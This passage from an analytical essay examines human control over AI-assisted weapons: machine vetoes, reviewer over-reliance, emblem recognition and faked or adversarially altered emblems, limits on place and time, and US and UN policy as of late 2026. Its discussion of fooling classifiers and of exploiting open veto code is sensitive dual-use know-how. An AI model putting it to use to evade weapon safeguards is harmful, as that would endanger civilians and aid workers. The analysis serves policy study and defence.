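Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, call their version of the veto "minimally-just" AI. A person selects the target and orders the strike as usual. Software in the weapon then looks for a short list of protected things, including the red cross symbol, the programmed locations of schools and hospitals, and signs of surrender. If one of these turns up unexpectedly in the target area, the weapon aborts the strike and logs the event.

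Galliott and Scholz contrast this minimal version with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a prototype meant to work out whether an attack is permissible, including whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. The minimal version only has to recognise a few things that rule an attack out, though Galliott and Scholz accept that some of these are much harder to recognise than others.

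The idea suits lock-on drones particularly well, because software could check the close-up pictures that no person sees once the link has failed.

A veto can also wrongly stop attacks on real targets. If it aborts 5% of them, the careful reviewer in the running example destroys 77 military vehicles instead of 81, and the other four can go on firing. A missile that aborts in flight could also do harm where it comes down. Galliott and Scholz make a moral argument and report no trials, so the error rates of such a weapon are unknown.

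### When people read silence as clearance

A machine that can only veto attacks can't start a wrongful one, but it can make people less careful. If reviewers working alone pass 10% of false targets and the veto catches 80% of those, 2% get through. Of the 495 civilian vehicles falsely flagged in the earlier example, about 10 would then be attacked, down from about 50 without the veto.

If the reviewers begin to count on the veto, they may pass more. At 30%, the final figure is 6%, which is still an improvement. At 50%, it is back to 10%, and beyond that the result is worse than before anyone installed the veto. If reviewers passed a share *w* of false targets before and *w*′ afterwards, and the veto catches a share *v* of what they pass, it helps only if

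*w*′ < *w* / (1 − *v*)

With *w* at 10%, a veto that catches half of the errors stops helping once reviewers pass 20% of false flags. A veto that catches at least 90% can't make things worse, even if reviewers pass every false flag. The over-reliant reviewer from the earlier example, who passed 40%, would still do better with the 80% veto than the careful reviewer did alone.

If a veto covers only a few kinds of error, its benefit is lost when reviewers become even slightly less careful. Suppose one falsely flagged vehicle in 20 carries an emblem and the software recognises 80% of emblems. The veto then catches only 4% of the false targets that reviewers pass. The break-even point is 10.4%, so the benefit disappears if the share of false targets that reviewers pass rises by half a percentage point across all vehicles.

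The two vetoes might look identical on a reviewer's screen. If the broad veto also stops 5% of attacks on real targets, then the odds that a vehicle is military are multiplied by 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75, when it does not trigger. When the emblem detector does not trigger, the odds are multiplied by only about 1.04.

Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, list "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the possible consequences of their proposal. An army could reduce the temptation to rely on the veto by hiding its result until the reviewer has committed to an answer, and by counting every strike the veto correctly stops as a reviewer's error. It could measure this reliance by planting false targets in an exercise and turning the veto on for only some reviewers.

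### Recognising emblems

According to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published in April 2026, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers and no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article warns that military training sets seem to leave out protective emblems or treat them as background. Aid convoys are also easy to mistake for military ones because they travel in organised groups, sometimes use armoured vehicles and stay in regular contact with armed forces to avoid attack.

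The article proposes pass/fail tests, in which an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike where a protected emblem is present. Before deploying a system, commanders would have to certify that testers had validated it for local aid groups and civilian conditions. The Red Cross would help set standards and supply training data.

An algorithm that never recommends anything would pass such a test, so testers should show it the same military-looking vehicle with and without the emblem. Even a perfect result on 59 randomly chosen pictures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 5%. The pictures should also resemble those that would reach the veto in use. Reviewers will already have rejected most vehicles with large, clean emblems, leaving those with dusty or half-hidden emblems. At 20 centimetres per pixel, a cross one metre wide on a lorry's roof covers 5 by 5 pixels,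 and a thermal camera may not show the paint at all.

The law gives special protection to the red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems. Many aid groups use their own logos, which software trained only on those three emblems could ignore. It could have ignored the markings on the World Central Kitchen convoy that Israeli forces struck in April 2024. Emblem recognition also doesn't address mistakes like the one in Kabul in August 2021, when an American drone strike killed an aid worker and nine other civilians after observers reportedly mistook the water jugs he was loading into a car for explosives. Just Security calls emblem recognition an achievable first step, which seems fair.

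### Fake emblems

Galliott and Scholz assume that some fighters will break the law of armed conflict by misusing protective symbols, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition lorry. They suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross to help expose fakes. Their weapon also responds only to protected objects that the targeting staff did not expect, so a strike can go ahead if staff have already established that a marked building is a disguised arms store.

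This exception stops the emblem from guaranteeing protection to anything that displays it, but it also removes protection from a real ambulance if analysts notice the cross and wrongly decide that it's a trick. The emblem is then no longer unexpected, so the weapon won't abort.

Just Security argues that an enemy's criminal misuse of the emblem doesn't cancel the duty to protect civilians. In practice, though, the more reliably weapons spare the emblem, the more an army gains by faking it. If 10 of 100 marked lorries are fakes, a perfect veto protects 90 real aid lorries and delays 10 attacks until someone can investigate. If 60 are fakes, many commanders would probably switch the veto off, leaving the 40 real aid lorries without its protection.

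An opponent might also alter an emblem so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which markings resembling wear made a classifier misread a stop sign, and a later one in which detectors still recognised signs altered this way. They want open access to the veto's code and training data so that many people can test the veto under realistic conditions. But opponents could practise on the same code and may find a weakness first.

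### Passers-by and old target files

One of Galliott and Scholz's examples is a guided bomb that strikes a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses. Software that detects civilians entering the scene could help, if it reacts in time. In the lock-on example, the chance that a passer-by entered the blast area was about 6% during an 18-second flight and 21% during a 72-second one. If the software detects 80% of arrivals and the drone needs five seconds to turn away, those risks fall to about 2.5% and 6%. On the short flight, most of the remaining risk comes from people who arrive in the last five seconds.

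Deciding which people to count is harder. The software on Ukrainian drones couldn't tell soldiers from civilians, and an alert for any person would abort most attacks on crewed guns. Such an alert would work better for targets where nobody should be present, such as an unattended radar.

Checks of old target files have more time to work. One might have caught the outdated record behind the Minab strike, but staff could again treat the lack of a warning as clearance. An expiry date avoids this by removing records from the target list unless someone has confirmed them in the past year, so a strike cannot go ahead on a forgotten record. But at ten minutes each, reconfirming 10,000 records would take one person 208 eight-hour days, and someone who has to get through 48 records a day may start confirming them without checking.

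### Limits on target, place and time

Vetoes are meant to catch individual mistakes, while limits on use reduce the opportunities to make them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and colleagues, 2020), published by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes three kinds of control. The first applies to the weapon and covers the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it operates, and fail-safes such as self-deactivation. The second applies to its surroundings, for instance by using it only where no civilians are present or by keeping them away with barriers and warnings. The third lets a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

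To see what limits on place and time can do, take a weapon with one warhead that circles over a road and attacks the first vehicle it labels military. Like the low-threshold recogniser, it flags 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones. One military vehicle passes per hour on average. If *c* is the number of civilian vehicles it would flag per hour and *m* the number of military ones, then:

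chance of attacking a civilian vehicle within *t* hours = [*c* / (*c* + *m*)] × [1 − exp(−(*c* + *m*) × *t*)]

| Place and time limit | Attacks a civilian vehicle | Attacks a military vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Busy road (60 civilian vehicles an hour), one hour | 75% | 23% |
| Busy road, 10 minutes | 37% | 11% |
| Quiet track (2 civilian vehicles an hour), one hour | 6% | 57% |
| Quiet track, 10 minutes | 2% | 14% |

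Moving the weapon to the quiet track makes it both safer and more effective. Shortening its flight lowers the chance of a correct attack and the chance of a mistaken one in the same proportion, so any attack that does occur is just as likely to be a mistake. A time limit is useful mainly because it leaves less time for what the commander knew about the road at launch to go out of date.

Limits on target type matter because an object can be labelled correctly and still not be a lawful target. A correct label is nearly enough to establish that an incoming missile is a lawful target, because missiles are military by nature, but it shows very little about whether a truck is one.

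The Department of Defense already requires autonomous weapons to complete attacks within the time and area that commanders intend, and otherwise to stop or seek an operator's input. But a small area isn't necessarily safe. Russian forces reportedly sent the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia to a single petrol station, but that station was in a city.

### How much control for which weapon

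The British roboticist Noel Sharkey concentrated on what the person does. His scale has five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks without a person.

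Sharkey accepts the first level, and the second if the person has enough time and information to deliberate. He rejects the third because people asked to approve a machine's choice tend to accept it too easily. In his view, a short veto window makes this worse because it leaves no time to doubt the choice.

The experiments on advice support part of this argument. People deferred to machines, but much less when they could check the answer themselves. An analyst who spends ten minutes studying clear footage before approving one target (level 3) may well judge better than an officer who picks 100 targets from a list in an hour (level 2). The time and evidence available probably matter more than the level.

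Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that the human control required should depend on the weapon and how it is used. In their account, a person has to catch malfunctions, remain accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions. A person who can only veto shots might be enough for a gun defending a ship from missiles, while a drone hunting vehicles in a town would need much more control. They would make strict control the default and allow exceptions only by international agreement.

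This seems more workable than one rule for every weapon, but the categories would be hard to define. A rule allowing looser control for "defence against missiles" would have covered the Patriot battery that mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The category would have to account for friendly and civilian aircraft nearby as well as the weapon's purpose.

### Is partial automation a stable stopping point?

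Mark Gubrud, an American physicist, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015 that the US category of "semi-autonomous" weapons offers little protection. The operator's selection can be just a signal to go ahead. In that case the weapon has every capability of an autonomous one, and its owner could remove the human step by changing the software.

Gubrud is right about the equipment. Someone inspecting a drone that has search software couldn't tell whether its owner always requires approval. This would make a treaty hard to verify, and an army under pressure could drop the requirement overnight.

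Others think human approval can lose its value even when it is still formally required. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that it may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Buzatu, in *Bombing Clouds*, warns that AI-assisted targeting can speed up and obscure decisions while people remain "formally in the loop", citing the war with Iran and its reported 1,000 or so targets in 24 hours. Shoker and Dorsey (2026), in *Testing the Limits*, argue that AI companies set a very low bar when their "red lines" focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company could keep to such red lines while its software supplied targets to officers who spent 20 seconds on each.

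A force can attack a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, and still scrutinise each for an hour if it has 125 analysts working eight hours each. When approval becomes nominal because there are too many targets, commanders have chosen to attack faster than their staff can check. Missile defence is different, because extra analysts don't give a ship more time before impact.

Others argue that a person can keep the important decision when some functions are automated. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz argued this in 2015, noting that armed forces had used homing munitions for decades without giving up the choice of target. Events since then offer their view some support. Phalanx, a US Navy gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, has been in service for more than 40 years, and navies still use it mainly for that narrow job. Many Ukrainian units also moved towards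 more human control when they chose fibre-optic drones.

That last example also shows that the stability is conditional. The units wanted a connection that jammers couldn't break, and that connection also kept a human in control. Beyond the cable's reach, units that want reliable hits have reason to prefer software that can finish the attack alone, and eventually software that can find the target. Partial automation is therefore likely to last where the human step helps a weapon hit its target or takes little time. Where that step slows the attack or depends on a fragile radio link, partial automation will probably need enforced rules, with records of what each person saw and how long they looked.

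### The UN talks after November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed to a two-year process in which government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

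The wording was the main obstacle. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries for formal treaty negotiations also failed.

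Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where decisions need only a majority.

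Those states could negotiate elsewhere, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets on their own would also exclude most of the systems described so far, in which a person approves what software recommends.

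### US policy in December 2026

The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 is still the latest published, and the update ordered in June is overdue. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting afresh. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technology (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). He is not very worried about changes, because he expects the military to want reliable weapons, but he would like Congress to write human judgement about the use of force into law.

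The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed something close to that in its annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it doesn't define those levels. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that the same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

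None of this was law by mid-November. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, but the full Senate had not taken up the committee's bill, and staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and work restarts under Democratic committee leaders, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

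The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command needs authorisation from Congress, but *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, according to a memo of 30 November, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation doesn't come. The memo's mission statement is about quickly building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems.

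The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's report on a Government Accountability Office review. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, which are non-binding guidance.

Current policy allows a machine veto if the government controls it. The White House memorandum that ordered the update also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A manufacturer that secretly built in its own refusal to strike marked ambulances would probably breach this requirement, but a veto the Pentagon ordered would not. The memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods for national-security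 AI. The pass/fail test for emblems could become one of them.
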